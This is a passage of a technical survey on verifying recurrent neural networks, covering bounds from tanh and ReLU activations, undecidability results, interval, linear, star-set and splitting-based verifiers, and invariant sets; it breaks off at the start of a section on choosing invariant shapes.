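The bound on a neuron's pre-activation doesn't depend on the number of time steps. Take a tanh neuron with recurrent weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, an input weight of 0.6, a bias of 0.1, and an input between −1 and 1. The absolute values of the weights add up to 2.2, so the pre-activation stays between −2.1 and 2.3 at every step. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at zero and about 0.039 at 2.3, so the slope at this neuron always stays between about 0.039 and 1.

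A tanh unit's output stays between -1 and 1, so a verifier that computes a box of possible outputs at each step never gets one wider than 2. A linear unit has no such limit. With a recurrent weight of 1.2, it makes a disturbance 1.2^50, or about 9,100, times as large after fifty steps. A ReLU unit with the same weight amplifies the disturbance equally as long as its state stays positive. The verifier's boxes for such units keep getting wider.

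Sometimes a proof needs only the bounds that the activation function places on the hidden state. If each h_i lies between −1 and 1, the output 0.5h_1 − 0.4h_2 + 0.3h_3 cannot exceed 1.2 in size, so the claim that it stays below 1.5 holds for every input over an unlimited horizon.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer used known limits on the inputs to narrow each neuron's slope range, but this improved their certified Lipschitz bounds only modestly. The example above suggests why. Its pre-activation range includes zero, where tanh is steepest, so the upper slope limit, which determines how much a disturbance can grow, is still 1. Only the lower limit improves, from 0 to 0.039. With a bias of 3 instead of 0.1, the pre-activation would stay between 0.8 and 5.2, and the slope would never exceed 0.56.

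### When tanh is only one term of the update

When tanh is the last operation in the update, every coordinate of the new state lies between −1 and 1, so this bound needs no further proof. If the update adds another term to the tanh output, the state may be unbounded, as with the memory cell of an LSTM.

*FlowFake* (Dhondiyal, Sharma and Vishwakarma, 2026) uses a recurrent network to detect synthetic speech. The network's state h has 32 entries and follows a differential equation. Its rate of change depends on an input term, the vector tanh(Wh), and a leak that pulls the state back towards a resting value. However large the recurrent weights W are, the tanh vector has a length of at most √32, about 5.7. If the input is bounded, the input term is too, but these two terms could still move the state arbitrarily far over time, so the proof of boundedness also needs the leak. The leak grows in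 proportion to the state's distance from the resting value, so when the state is far enough away, the leak outweighs the other two terms and pulls it back.

The safety guarantee in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) also assumes a bounded function. The network models a physical system, and its state z moves over a learned energy landscape. Friction lowers the energy and external inputs can raise it. If the energy rises without limit in every direction, the states below any energy level form a bounded region. The state can leave that region only if the inputs supply enough energy to raise it above that level.

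With one hidden layer and no biases, the energy is

H(z) = ½‖z‖² − F(Wz)

where the activation function is the gradient of F. If the activation function is bounded, F grows at most in proportion to ‖z‖, so the quadratic term dominates far from the origin and the energy rises in every direction. For deeper networks, Betteti and colleagues prove that a bounded activation function in the first hidden layer is enough. The sigmoid, tanh and hard-tanh satisfy this condition. ReLU does not, because its F is ½·max(0, s)², which is itself quadratic.

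The difference is easy to see with one state variable and a weight of 2. With ReLU, the energy for positive z is ½z² − 2z² = −1.5z². It falls forever, and the state runs off to infinity. With tanh, F(s) is ln cosh(s), which is never larger than |s|, so the energy is at least ½z² − 2|z|. The landscape then has two valleys, near z = −2 and z = 2. If friction and input strength are both 1, the state follows

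dz/dt = −z + 2·tanh(2z) + u

At z = 0.5, the first two terms push the state up at a rate of 1.02, and at z = 3.41 they push it down at a rate of 1.41. So an input u of size 1.02 or less cannot drive the state out of the interval from 0.5 to 3.41, however long it acts.

Besides the range bound, this guarantee requires that friction act everywhere on the edge of the region and that the landscape not be flat anywhere along it. The tolerated input is the smallest ratio of energy loss to input leverage over the whole edge. The edge is two points in one dimension but a curved surface in twelve, where sampling can overestimate this minimum but never underestimate it. Betteti and colleagues therefore also derive a lower bound on the tolerated input from the steepness of the landscape.

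In their experiments on a double-well oscillator, the tolerated input was 0.4 in normalised units, compared with 0.0005 for an earlier energy-based design. Boundedness did not make the predictions accurate. On a type of drone flight missing from the training data, their model was less accurate than an unconstrained network over the first half second, but its error levelled off over five seconds while the unconstrained network's kept growing.

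ReLU can still appear in deeper layers, or in the first layer if something else makes the energy rise. In the one-variable example, a weight below 1 would be enough.

### What the box leaves open

The free box is the same for every set of weights, so it cannot distinguish a good network from a bad one. For the one-bit memory discussed earlier, the box contains both values of the bit, so it does not show whether the network keeps the bit. If the output in the example above had to stay below 0.8, the limit of 1.2 would not show whether it does.

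A range bound also does not limit sensitivity. If h_t = tanh(1.2·h_(t−1)) replaces the linear unit and starts at zero, a disturbance of 0.0001 grows to 0.54 within fifty steps, about 5,400-fold, and later levels off near 0.66. The Lipschitz constant over fifty steps, with respect to the starting state, is 9,100, the same as for the linear unit, because tanh has a slope of 1 at zero.

Networks with bounded activation functions can even be chaotic. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in Random Neural Networks*, studied large networks of tanh units with random connections. Activity dies out when the connections are weak, but above a critical connection strength it never settles, and nearby states move apart exponentially even though every unit's output stays between −1 and 1.

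Two units are enough for chaos if they are saturated-linear, which means that they clip their input to the range 0 to 1:

a_t = clip(2a_(t−1) − 2b_(t−1))

b_t = clip(4a_(t−1) − 4b_(t−1) − 1)

If b starts at clip(2a_0 − 1), then a doubles at each step while it is below ½ and changes to 2 − 2a when it is above. The distance between two runs doubles at each step while both are on the same side of ½. An interval of starting values a millionth wide spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1 within 25 steps. The exact reachable set for a is then the whole range, so no verifier can prove a tighter range for a than the free box gives.

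Stability therefore has to come from the weights. The methods Hamelbeck and Schiffer list for ensuring stability, including those for gated networks, constrain the network's weights or structure.

### Computing inside the box

As the two-unit network runs, whether a is above or below ½ depends on deeper and deeper binary digits of its starting value. With exact arithmetic, a bounded state can hold unlimited information in its digits. Siegelmann and Sontag used this in the early 1990s to prove that recurrent networks with saturated-linear units and rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

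*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) explains how to encode a string of bits as a number s in base 4, writing the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1, so that "10" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Plain binary fails because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and because reading the first digit would require a jump at ½, which no continuous function has. In base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, no valid number lies between ½ and ¾, so a saturated-linear unit can read the first bit as clip(4s − 2). The network removes that bit by computing 4s − 3 if it is 1 or 4s − 1 if it is 0, and adds a new first bit by computing s/4 + 3/4 for a 1 or s/4 + 1/4 for a 0.

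Each number stored in this way works as a stack. As *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) recounts, a machine with two stacks can do whatever a Turing machine can, and the number of hidden units needed grows only in proportion to the machine's size. Deciding whether the network ever enters a state that means "halted" is then the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every machine. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for recurrent language models.

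Bollig's undecidability proof, by contrast, relies on ReLU units, whose values can grow without limit. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) credits another ReLU construction to Hyötyniemi, who encoded a machine with two counters. Bounding the state prevents the use of arbitrarily large numbers, but the saturated-linear construction uses increasingly precise numbers instead.

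Bournez and colleagues study ReLU networks that map the box [0, 1]^4 into itself and take no input after the start. Each update may use many layers, but no layer is wider than four neurons. They ask whether some starting state in one box leads to a state in another box within T steps. How hard this question is depends on how it states T.

- If T is written in unary, as T tally marks, the question is NP-complete.
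- If T is an ordinary binary number, a horizon of a million steps takes only 20 digits to write. The question is then NEXP-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.
- With no limit on T, the question is undecidable.

To prove this for boxes, Bournez and colleagues had to handle starting states that encode no valid string, which make up almost the entire box. A run from one of these could reach the target by accident and give a false answer about the machine. Their network's fourth coordinate is therefore a flag that rises above zero and stays there if the run reads an invalid digit. They conclude that the computation required for certification grows with the number of steps rather than with the width of the network.

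These constructions need exact arithmetic, and even a small disturbance would corrupt the later digits. Real hardware stores finitely many digits, so every question about it is decidable in principle, but a hundred 32-bit numbers can take 2^3200 combinations of values, too many to check exhaustively. Individual trained networks may still be easy to verify, but a bounded activation function does not remove the general limit.

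### Exact answers for ReLU, tolerances for tanh

A solver can determine exactly whether a bound holds for a ReLU network over a fixed horizon. Each ReLU in the unrolled network either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once the solver has fixed this choice for every unit, the network is linear, and a linear program can check the bound for that combination. Ten units over twenty steps give 2^200 combinations, but a good solver rules out large groups of them at once.

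Hard-tanh works the same way, with three cases per unit. The usual mixed-integer encoding represents each choice of case by a whole-number variable and needs a finite limit on every pre-activation. When the inputs are bounded, hard-tanh's fixed output range provides a limit that does not grow with the horizon.

These solvers do not apply to tanh because it has no straight pieces. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) covers networks without loops that may use ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It shows that an algorithm can answer every exact question about these networks if and only if there is an algorithm that can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such a decision algorithm exists,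 and the problem is still open. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for networks with smooth activation functions.

*Verisig* (2018) proves that questions about sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are decidable under mild conditions. But an unrolled recurrent network has a layer for every time step, so the result covers only one step.

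The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance δ. In Bournez and colleagues' version, a solver must return "yes" if some run comes within δ of the target region and "no" if every run stays more than 2δ away, and may return either answer in between. With this tolerance and a horizon written in unary, the question is NP-complete for tanh and the sigmoid, just as the exact question is for ReLU. A user who chooses a smooth function therefore gives up the exact answer near the threshold, but the problem stays in the same complexity class.

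dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, works with a tolerance that the user sets. Its errors go in one direction, as *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) explains. If dReal finds that the relaxed constraints have no solution, the exact constraints have none either, so its proofs are valid. A solution that it does find may exist only because of the tolerance. The same paper notes that dReal limits the size of the network in practice, and its illustration uses a single hidden layer of 16 neurons.

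One way round this limit is to give the nonlinear solver only small problems. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020) do this in *DIFFRNN*, a tool for proving that a compressed recurrent network's output stays within ε of the original's. An earlier tool proved similar bounds for ReLU networks by relying on ReLU being piecewise linear, which tanh and the sigmoid are not. DIFFRNN replaces these smooth functions with linear bounds, uses dReal to check that the bounds enclose them, and returns either "proved" or "unknown".

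To test the approach, Mohammadinejad and colleagues compared a network with an identical copy of itself. POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, could not prove any limit below 2.0 on the difference between the two outputs, although the true difference is zero. POPQORN was not designed to use the relationship between matching neurons in the two copies. DIFFRNN uses this relationship and could prove every positive limit. In this case, approximation therefore loosened the bounds less than ignoring what the two networks have in common.

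### Clipping, normalisation, small weights and polynomials

A designer who can still choose the activation function can use hard-tanh, which keeps each unit's output between -1 and 1 and allows exact solving because it is piecewise linear. But replacing tanh with hard-tanh after training changes a unit's output by up to 0.24, so a proof about the clipped network does not carry over to the original.

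Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the hidden vector at each step so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Before any learned rescaling, a vector with n entries therefore has length at most √n, so even a ReLU network gets a range bound. The slope bound is poor because dividing by the spread of the entries magnifies small differences when the entries are almost equal, by a factor of up to 316 if the designer adds the common safety constant of 10⁻⁵ to the variance. Normalisation also means that a ReLU network is no longer piecewise linear.

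ReLU with small enough recurrent weights needs no clipping. Let a be the largest factor by which W_h can stretch a vector, and let c be the largest contribution from the input and the bias. Since ReLU maps zero to zero and has a slope of at most 1,

‖h_t‖ ≤ a·‖h_(t−1)‖ + c

If a is below 1, a state that starts within c/(1 − a) of the origin stays within that distance. With c = 1, the limit is 5 for a = 0.8 and 100 for a = 0.99. This proof uses the slope bound instead of a range bound, and it depends on the weights. The drawback is that such a network contracts, so whatever its state stores fades.

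Polynomial activation functions allow a different kind of proof. To show that a polynomial p never falls below a number λ on the allowed inputs, a solver tries to write p − λ as a sum of squares, plus squares multiplied by expressions that are never negative on those inputs. If it succeeds, p is at least λ on all of those inputs.

Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda (2026), in *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization*, applied this to a network with the activation function t + αt³. The network has 20 stages, a state with three entries, and one input between −1 and 1 at each stage. The final state, written in terms of the inputs alone, would be a polynomial of degree 3^20, about 3.5 billion. They instead kept the state at each stage as a separate variable, so that every equation is cubic and connects only neighbouring stages. In all 50 random runs, the one entry of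 the state they bounded stayed within its certified limits, which appeared tight.

The example is an easier case than most recurrent networks because its weights are small and each stage has its own, which strictly makes it a feed-forward network. This matters because a cubic function has no bound on its range and no upper limit on its slope. For example, a unit that starts at 2 and updates as h_t = h_(t−1) + 0.1·h_(t−1)³ exceeds 16 million after five steps.

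The solver's numbers also need checking. Balada Gaggioli and colleagues tried their two proposed methods on a polynomial with 1,000 variables and a true minimum of 2. Both methods are supposed to give lower bounds, but they returned 2.05 and 2.08. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to computational error.

Other polynomial designs recover some of the missing bounds. The networks in *RampoNN* (2025) use learned polynomials in Bernstein form, where a polynomial's values on an interval always lie between its smallest and largest coefficients. A verifier can therefore read a range for each unit from the coefficients. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) introduces two semialgebraic activation functions, which polynomial equations and inequalities can describe exactly.

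A semialgebraic function can be both bounded and smooth. One example is y = z/√(1 + z²), which satisfies y²(1 + z²) = z² with y and z of the same sign. Like tanh, it has outputs between −1 and 1 and a slope between 0 and 1. Tarski's problem is open only for the exponential function. Statements about real numbers that use only addition and multiplication are decidable, so exact questions about a network with this activation over a fixed horizon are decidable too. The general algorithms for deciding them are far too slow for large networks.

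If the network uses tanh, a verifier can replace it with a polynomial plus an error band. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses this method to check candidate bounds on activation functions that are not piecewise polynomial. A bound that holds everywhere in the band also holds for the original function, but a wide band can make a true bound impossible to prove.

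## Following sets of states step by step

A linear bound or an error band covers one activation function at one step. To bound a run of T steps, a verifier applies such bounds repeatedly:

1. Enclose the allowed starting states in a simple set S_0.
2. Push every state in S_0, with every allowed input, through one update, and enclose the results in a simple set S_1.
3. Do the same with S_1, then S_2, and so on up to S_T.
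4. Compute the range of the output over S_T and compare it with the claim.

If S_(t−1) contains every state the network can be in at step t−1, then S_t contains every state it can be in at step t. By induction, a claim that holds over S_T holds at step T of every allowed run. To prove a claim about the whole run, the verifier checks the set at every step. The methods below differ mainly in the shape of the sets, which determines how much information the verifier keeps about which values can occur together.

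### Boxes

The simplest shape is a box, with one interval for each entry of the state. Interval arithmetic adds [a, b] and [c, d] to get [a + c, b + d], and subtracts them to get [a − d, b − c]. Because tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU never decrease, applying them to the two ends of an interval gives the exact range of outputs. The procedure takes little more computation than two ordinary runs of the network. For the toy network that keeps a running total, it gives exactly 0 to 3t at step t.

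The result is exact there because each input appears only once in the calculation. When a quantity appears twice, interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated. Mohammadinejad and colleagues give the example of 5x − 4x with x between −1 and 1. This expression equals x, so it lies between −1 and 1, but subtracting the interval [−4, 4] from [−5, 5] gives [−9, 9].

A recurrent network mixes the entries of its state at every step, so this loss can recur at every step. Take a memory with two entries, p and q, that rotates by 45 degrees each time:

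p_t = 0.707·p_(t−1) − 0.707·q_(t−1)

q_t = 0.707·p_(t−1) + 0.707·q_(t−1)

Suppose both entries start between −r and r. The rotation turns this square without changing its size. But a box must have sides parallel to the axes, and the smallest such box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide. The next update rotates that larger box, including corners that no run can reach, and the width grows by √2 again. After 20 steps, the box is 1,024 (2^10) times as wide as at the start, while the true set has turned through 900 degrees and exactly fills the original square.

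The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls this growth the "wrapping effect", its established name. It says this effect is why errors compounded rapidly when verifiers simply chained bounds on a neural controller with bounds on the system it controls.

Applying tanh to both right-hand sides keeps the box from growing without limit, but it can still be too loose to be useful. With r = 0.01, the interval for each entry widens to ±0.51 by step 12 and levels off at about ±0.82. The true states never get further than 0.0142 from the origin, because rotation preserves a vector's length and tanh can only shrink its entries. After 20 steps, the box therefore includes values 58 times as large as any the network can reach. A verifier that uses boxes cannot prove the true claim that p stays below 0.5 for 20 steps.

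### Linear bounds carried backward

A verifier can avoid most of this loss by writing its bounds as formulas in the inputs and calculating numbers only at the end. In the example above, it subtracts 4x from 5x to get x, then inserts the range of x. CROWN, a verification method for feed-forward networks, extends this idea to activation functions by enclosing each one between two straight lines. *POPQORN* (2019) brought such linear bounds to recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs.

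Lin and Hong write out the calculation for a network with two time steps. Let z_t = W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b be the vector of pre-activations at step t, and let F = w·h_2 + b_o be the score of one class. The verifier first finds a range [l, u] for every pre-activation, and then two lines that enclose the activation function over that range:

α_L z + β_L ≤ φ(z) ≤ α_U z + β_U

If a ReLU's input range [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, both lines coincide with the function over that range. If the range includes zero, both lines have slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line is higher by −lu/(u − l).

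To bound F from above, the verifier works backward from the output. Each unit in h_2 has a weight in w. If the weight is positive, the verifier substitutes the unit's upper line, and if it is negative, the lower line. Let Λ_2 be the row of weights after multiplication by the slopes of the chosen lines, and η_2 the sum of the weights times their offsets. Then

F ≤ Λ_2 z_2 + η_2 + b_o

Since z_2 contains W_h h_1, the units in h_1 now have the weights Λ_2 W_h. The same substitution at step 1 produces Λ_1 and η_1, and the bound becomes

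F ≤ Λ_1 W_h h_0 + Λ_1(W_x x_1 + b) + Λ_2(W_x x_2 + b) + η_1 + η_2 + b_o

The right-hand side now depends only on the inputs and the fixed starting state. If each input x_t can be anywhere within a distance ε of a recorded value, the largest value of the right-hand side is its value at the recorded inputs plus the sum of ε‖Λ_t W_x‖ over all steps. This norm is the dual of the one that measures the distance, and for Euclidean distance the two are the same. Longer sequences need more substitutions of the same kind.

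On the rotating memory, this procedure multiplies the 20 rotation matrices together before it computes any range, so the bound is exactly r. With tanh, the bound stays close to 0.01 because tanh is almost straight near zero and the two lines nearly coincide.

When a unit's upper and lower bounding lines differ, the linear method loses part of the dependence between units. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) for the same x between −1 and 1, and the next step subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but boxes only bound it between −1 and 1. The linear method bounds the first unit from above by 0.5x + 0.5 and the second from below by 0.5x, so the terms in x cancel, giving an upper bound of 0.5 on the difference.

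Each range [l, u] needs its own backward pass through all the earlier steps, so the work grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. Lin and Hong certify a decision when the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. Bounding the scores separately may lose some of the dependence between them, since they all depend on the same hidden state. Bounding the difference between two scores directly is tighter.

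### Planes for products of gates

In an LSTM, each entry of the hidden state is a product, σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid, x is the pre-activation of a gate and y is the memory cell. The graph of this product is a curved surface over a rectangle, so the verifier needs a plane below it and another above it. No formula gives the best planes, so POPQORN searches for them by gradient descent, separately for every unit, which is slow.

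*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster method, implemented in a tool called PROVER. For the lower plane, PROVER samples 100 points of the rectangle and uses a linear program to find the plane that fits most closely under the surface at those points. The surface may still dip below the plane between them, so PROVER computes the largest such violation exactly, by evaluating the gap at the corners and wherever its derivatives are zero, and lowers the plane by that amount. This correction makes the plane a valid bound even though it was chosen from samples. The verifiers discussed earlier instead put sampled ranges directly into a proof.

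The plane closest to the surface doesn't always give the best bound on the final output. PROVER computes five candidate planes, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from samples of triangular parts of it. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the final bound. In a test on handwritten digits with a two-layer LSTM, this adjustment raised the share of certified images from 39% to 89% at one size of perturbation.

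Ryou and colleagues also compared PROVER with POPQORN on an LSTM that reads each image in seven slices. For changes to the first slice, which pass through every step, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. PROVER took 348 seconds with the adjustment and 65 without it, and both versions certified larger changes than POPQORN did.

Sequence length affected precision more than network size did. When every pixel could change by 0.01, PROVER certified 91% of correctly classified images for an LSTM that read each image in four slices, and 63% for one that read it in seven. With four slices, increasing the hidden units from 32 to 128 did not reduce precision, and PROVER certified 95%.

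A separate experiment on spoken digits shows how much it helps to track the dependence between values. Before the sound reaches the network, a fixed procedure squares the signal's frequency components and takes logarithms. Ryou and colleagues replaced their linear bounds on these two operations with plain intervals, which ignore this dependence, and left the rest of the verifier unchanged. For noise at a ten-thousandth of the signal's peak, the share of certified recordings fell from 70% to 20%.

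Later work has tightened the bounds on gate products further. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) introduces the verifier DeepPrism and reports a notable improvement on image and speech tasks.

### Star sets

A star set describes states as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h = c + a_1 v_1 + … + a_m v_m

The weights a_i take all values that satisfy given linear constraints. Multiplying a star set by a matrix changes c and the directions but not the constraints, so another star set exactly represents the result of a rotation or any other linear map. Each new input adds its own weights and constraints.

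*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to use star sets for recurrent ReLU networks. The exact method splits a star in two whenever a unit's pre-activation can have either sign, so that the unit is linear on each part. For the two identical ReLU units in the example, the difference is exactly 0 on both parts. Together, the stars make up the exact reachable set, so the method is sound and complete for a fixed horizon. It can also return every input sequence that violates the claim.

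The number of stars can reach 2^(nT) for n hidden units and T steps, which can make the method slow. Tran and colleagues tested a small network on 25 input sequences, in which each value could change by up to 0.01. For ten of the sequences, a single star was still enough after 20 steps. For the worst one, the number of stars grew from 3 at 5 steps to 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, and the running time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. On average, the method was still about ten times as fast at 20 steps as RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues.

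Their approximate method never splits. For each ReLU whose pre-activation z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, it adds one new weight a for the unit's output and three constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. The triangle is tighter than the earlier pair of parallel lines. The lower of those lines allows an output of −0.5 for z = −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative. But on the two identical units, the triangles still allow a difference of 0.5.

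Finding l and u precisely takes two linear programs per unit at every step. A user can save time by having the verifier estimate some or all of the ranges from the bounds on the individual weights. On a network with two hidden layers of four memory units each, the verifier proved 21 of 25 inputs robust over 20 steps when it solved all the linear programs, taking 509 seconds on average. When it only estimated the ranges, it proved 12 inputs robust and took under half a second.

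The exact method's results also contradicted earlier ones. RnnVerify, the tool of Jacoby and colleagues, had certified the small network as robust on all 25 inputs for every horizon from 2 to 20 steps. Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 at 20 steps. When they raised the allowed change from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still certified all 25 as robust. Counterexamples are stronger evidence than a tool's output because anyone can check them by running the network.

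*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the growing collection of stars with a single hybrid zonotope, a set that can cover many separate pieces because its description includes on/off variables. The description grows with the number of ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative. To keep it within a chosen limit, the method treats some of these ReLUs exactly and approximates the others with triangles.

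### Following the difference between two networks

If the claim compares two networks, the verifier can follow their difference instead of each state separately. This is how DIFFRNN, the tool for checking compressed networks, avoids most of the loss that POPQORN suffered on two identical copies. Let δ_t be the difference between the two hidden states, and let ΔW_h and ΔW_x be the differences between the weights. With equal biases, the pre-activations at step t differ by

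W′_h δ_(t−1) + ΔW_h h_(t−1) + ΔW_x x_t

where W′_h belongs to the compressed network. If compression barely changed the weights, the last two terms are small. For identical networks every term is zero.

DIFFRNN then needs the range of σ(z + d) − σ(z), where z is the original pre-activation and d is the difference. This expression increases with d, so its extremes occur at the ends of the range of d. For a fixed d, the extreme over z lies at an end of the range of z or at −d/2. DIFFRNN can therefore find the range by checking a short list of cases. The products in LSTMs are harder to bound, so a numerical optimiser first estimates a range, and DIFFRNN widens it until dReal confirms that it is valid.

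Mohammadinejad and colleagues illustrate the gain by comparing a network of two sigmoid units with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. After two inputs, POPQORN's bounds on the difference between the two networks' outputs were −1.91 and 1.93, and DIFFRNN's were −0.34 and 0.54.

### Splitting a neuron's range

When the bounds are too loose to prove a claim, the verifier can split one neuron's pre-activation range in two and try to prove the claim for each half. The claim holds if both proofs succeed. For a ReLU, splitting at zero removes the error at that neuron. Over the range −2 to 2, for example, the two parallel lines that bound the ReLU are 1 apart before the split, and on each half they coincide with the function.

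Tanh is curved on both sides of zero, so cutting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but never makes them exact. Over the same range, the closest pair of parallel lines enclosing tanh is 0.40 apart, and on each half it is still 0.28 apart.

Each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier must choose its splits carefully. Lin and Hong rank neurons by SHAP, which estimates each neuron's contribution to the network's output. They keep the five highest-ranked neurons whose range includes zero and split those at the earliest time steps first, because a tighter bound at an early step also tightens all later ones. In an illustrative example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and the next-highest class at most 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting one neuron at the first step changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the proof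 succeeds.

Lin and Hong tested networks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 hidden units. Some read small CIFAR-10 photographs as sequences of 8 to 32 steps, and others read the pen strokes of handwritten digits over 30 to 45 steps. For each setting, they took the first 50 samples and raised the allowed change at each step from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the linear bounds from POPQORN first failed. They then applied splitting at that size and counted a sample as recovered if the proof succeeded.

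On CIFAR-10, the number of recovered samples was as follows:

| Sequence length | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 32 units | ReLU, 64 units | tanh, 16 units | tanh, 32 units | tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| 12 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| 24 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 32 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

The linear bounds failed at some point on all 50 samples, except in three of the ReLU settings, where they failed on 43 to 47. Splitting neurons generally recovered fewer samples as sequences got longer. The drop was sharpest for tanh with 64 units, from 30 samples at length 8 to 4 at length 32. A network with 64 units has 2,048 neurons to bound over 32 steps, and splitting at most five of them in any one case removes little of the accumulated error. With 128 units, splitting recovered 25 samples at length 8 for each activation function.

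The pen-stroke sequences were harder. With 16 tanh units, splitting recovered 30 samples at length 30 and 16 at length 45. With 128 tanh units, it recovered 3 at length 30, 1 at length 45, and none at the two lengths in between. ReLU did better than tanh in most of the wider networks, which is consistent with a split being exact for ReLU.

These counts give little information about how much more robustness splitting can prove. A recovered sample gained at least one increment of 0.001 over the last size that the linear bounds had certified, but it may have gained more. Lin and Hong also note that 50 samples may not represent the whole test set, and that another training run or another random draw in the SHAP ranking could change the results.

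They tested LSTMs only on a small scale, with 4 to 32 units reading digits over 1 to 7 steps. They chose the cut that minimised the area between the upper and lower bounds, which takes longer than cutting at zero. With 8 units, splitting recovered 22 samples at length 1, 38 at length 2, 23 at length 4 and 15 at length 7. The number rose at first partly because more samples failed the first attempt and so could be recovered. With 16 units, the share of failed samples that splitting recovered fell steadily, from 23 of 27 at length 1 to 8 of 50 at length 7. Each extra step of an LSTM adds four more gate functions for the verifier to approximate.

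Splitting always took longer than computing the linear bounds alone, because the verifier must recompute every later step for each case. The overhead was consistently larger for tanh than for ReLU. Ranking the neurons also took longer on longer sequences, but most of the extra time went into checking the cases. Lin and Hong describe their method as sound but incomplete.

### Learned dynamics in continuous time

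Some recurrent networks have no separate time steps. Their state follows a differential equation, as in the speech detector discussed earlier, so a verifier has to enclose every state the network passes through during a time interval, not only those at its endpoints. Musau and Johnson (2018), in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, proposed two small networks of this kind as test problems. One has five neurons and imitates a swinging pendulum, and the other imitates a system that settles at a fixed point. Both were easy to simulate, but two leading reachability tools of the time, Flow* and C2E2, could not compute reachable sets for either.

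Newer methods combine linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which describe a set of states as a polynomial plus an error interval. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses polynomials of degree one:

x = c + A·s + e

Here s stands for the uncertain initial quantities, each within a fixed range, and e is an error inside a box. Applying CROWN to the network with the same slope for the upper and lower bounds gives an output of the same form, so the verifier can repeat the step. The term A·s keeps the linear dependence on the initial uncertainty. The method encloses the remaining error in a new box at each step, so that part can still be subject to the wrapping effect.

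Enclosing the solutions of a differential equation takes intricate code. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) presents a way to check the results of Taylor-model tools independently and reports soundness bugs in two existing implementations.

Longer time spans remain difficult for any exact method. Bournez and colleagues extend their hardness results to piecewise-linear networks that define a differential equation in five dimensions, with the run approximated by discrete steps. They attribute the rapid slowdown of complete verifiers over longer time spans to this hardness. But these are worst-case results, so a slowdown on a particular trained network may have other causes, such as loose bounds.

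## Invariant sets that hold for all time

Each calculation that follows a set of states forward covers one more step, so it never gets to the end of a run that has no fixed end. An invariant set can cover such a run. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, state three conditions for a set I that proves a safety claim:

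1. Every starting state is in I.
2. One update from any state in I, with any allowed input, leads to a state in I.
3. No unsafe state is in I.

The proof is by induction. The run starts in I and no update takes it outside I, so the run never becomes unsafe. Checking a single update therefore covers every horizon.

For example, verifiers that use boxes could not prove that entry p of the rotating memory with tanh stays below 0.5 for 20 steps. The disc of all states within 0.0142 of the origin is an invariant set that contains all the starting states. Neither the rotation nor tanh can move a state farther from the origin, and this memory takes no input, so every update keeps the state inside the disc. Therefore p stays at or below 0.0142 for any number of steps.

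Finite test runs cannot establish that a bound holds for all time, because a run of T steps does not show what happens at step T + 1. A ReLU unit that starts at 0 and adds 0.001 at every step stays below 10 for 9,999 steps and reaches 10 at the next one. Any number of 5,000-step tests would pass. A proof by induction fails immediately because this unit, like the toy network that keeps a running total, has no bounded invariant set.

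If a safety claim is true, the set of all states the network can reach is an invariant set that proves it. But it is hard to find an invariant set simple enough to write down and check.

### Choosing a shape

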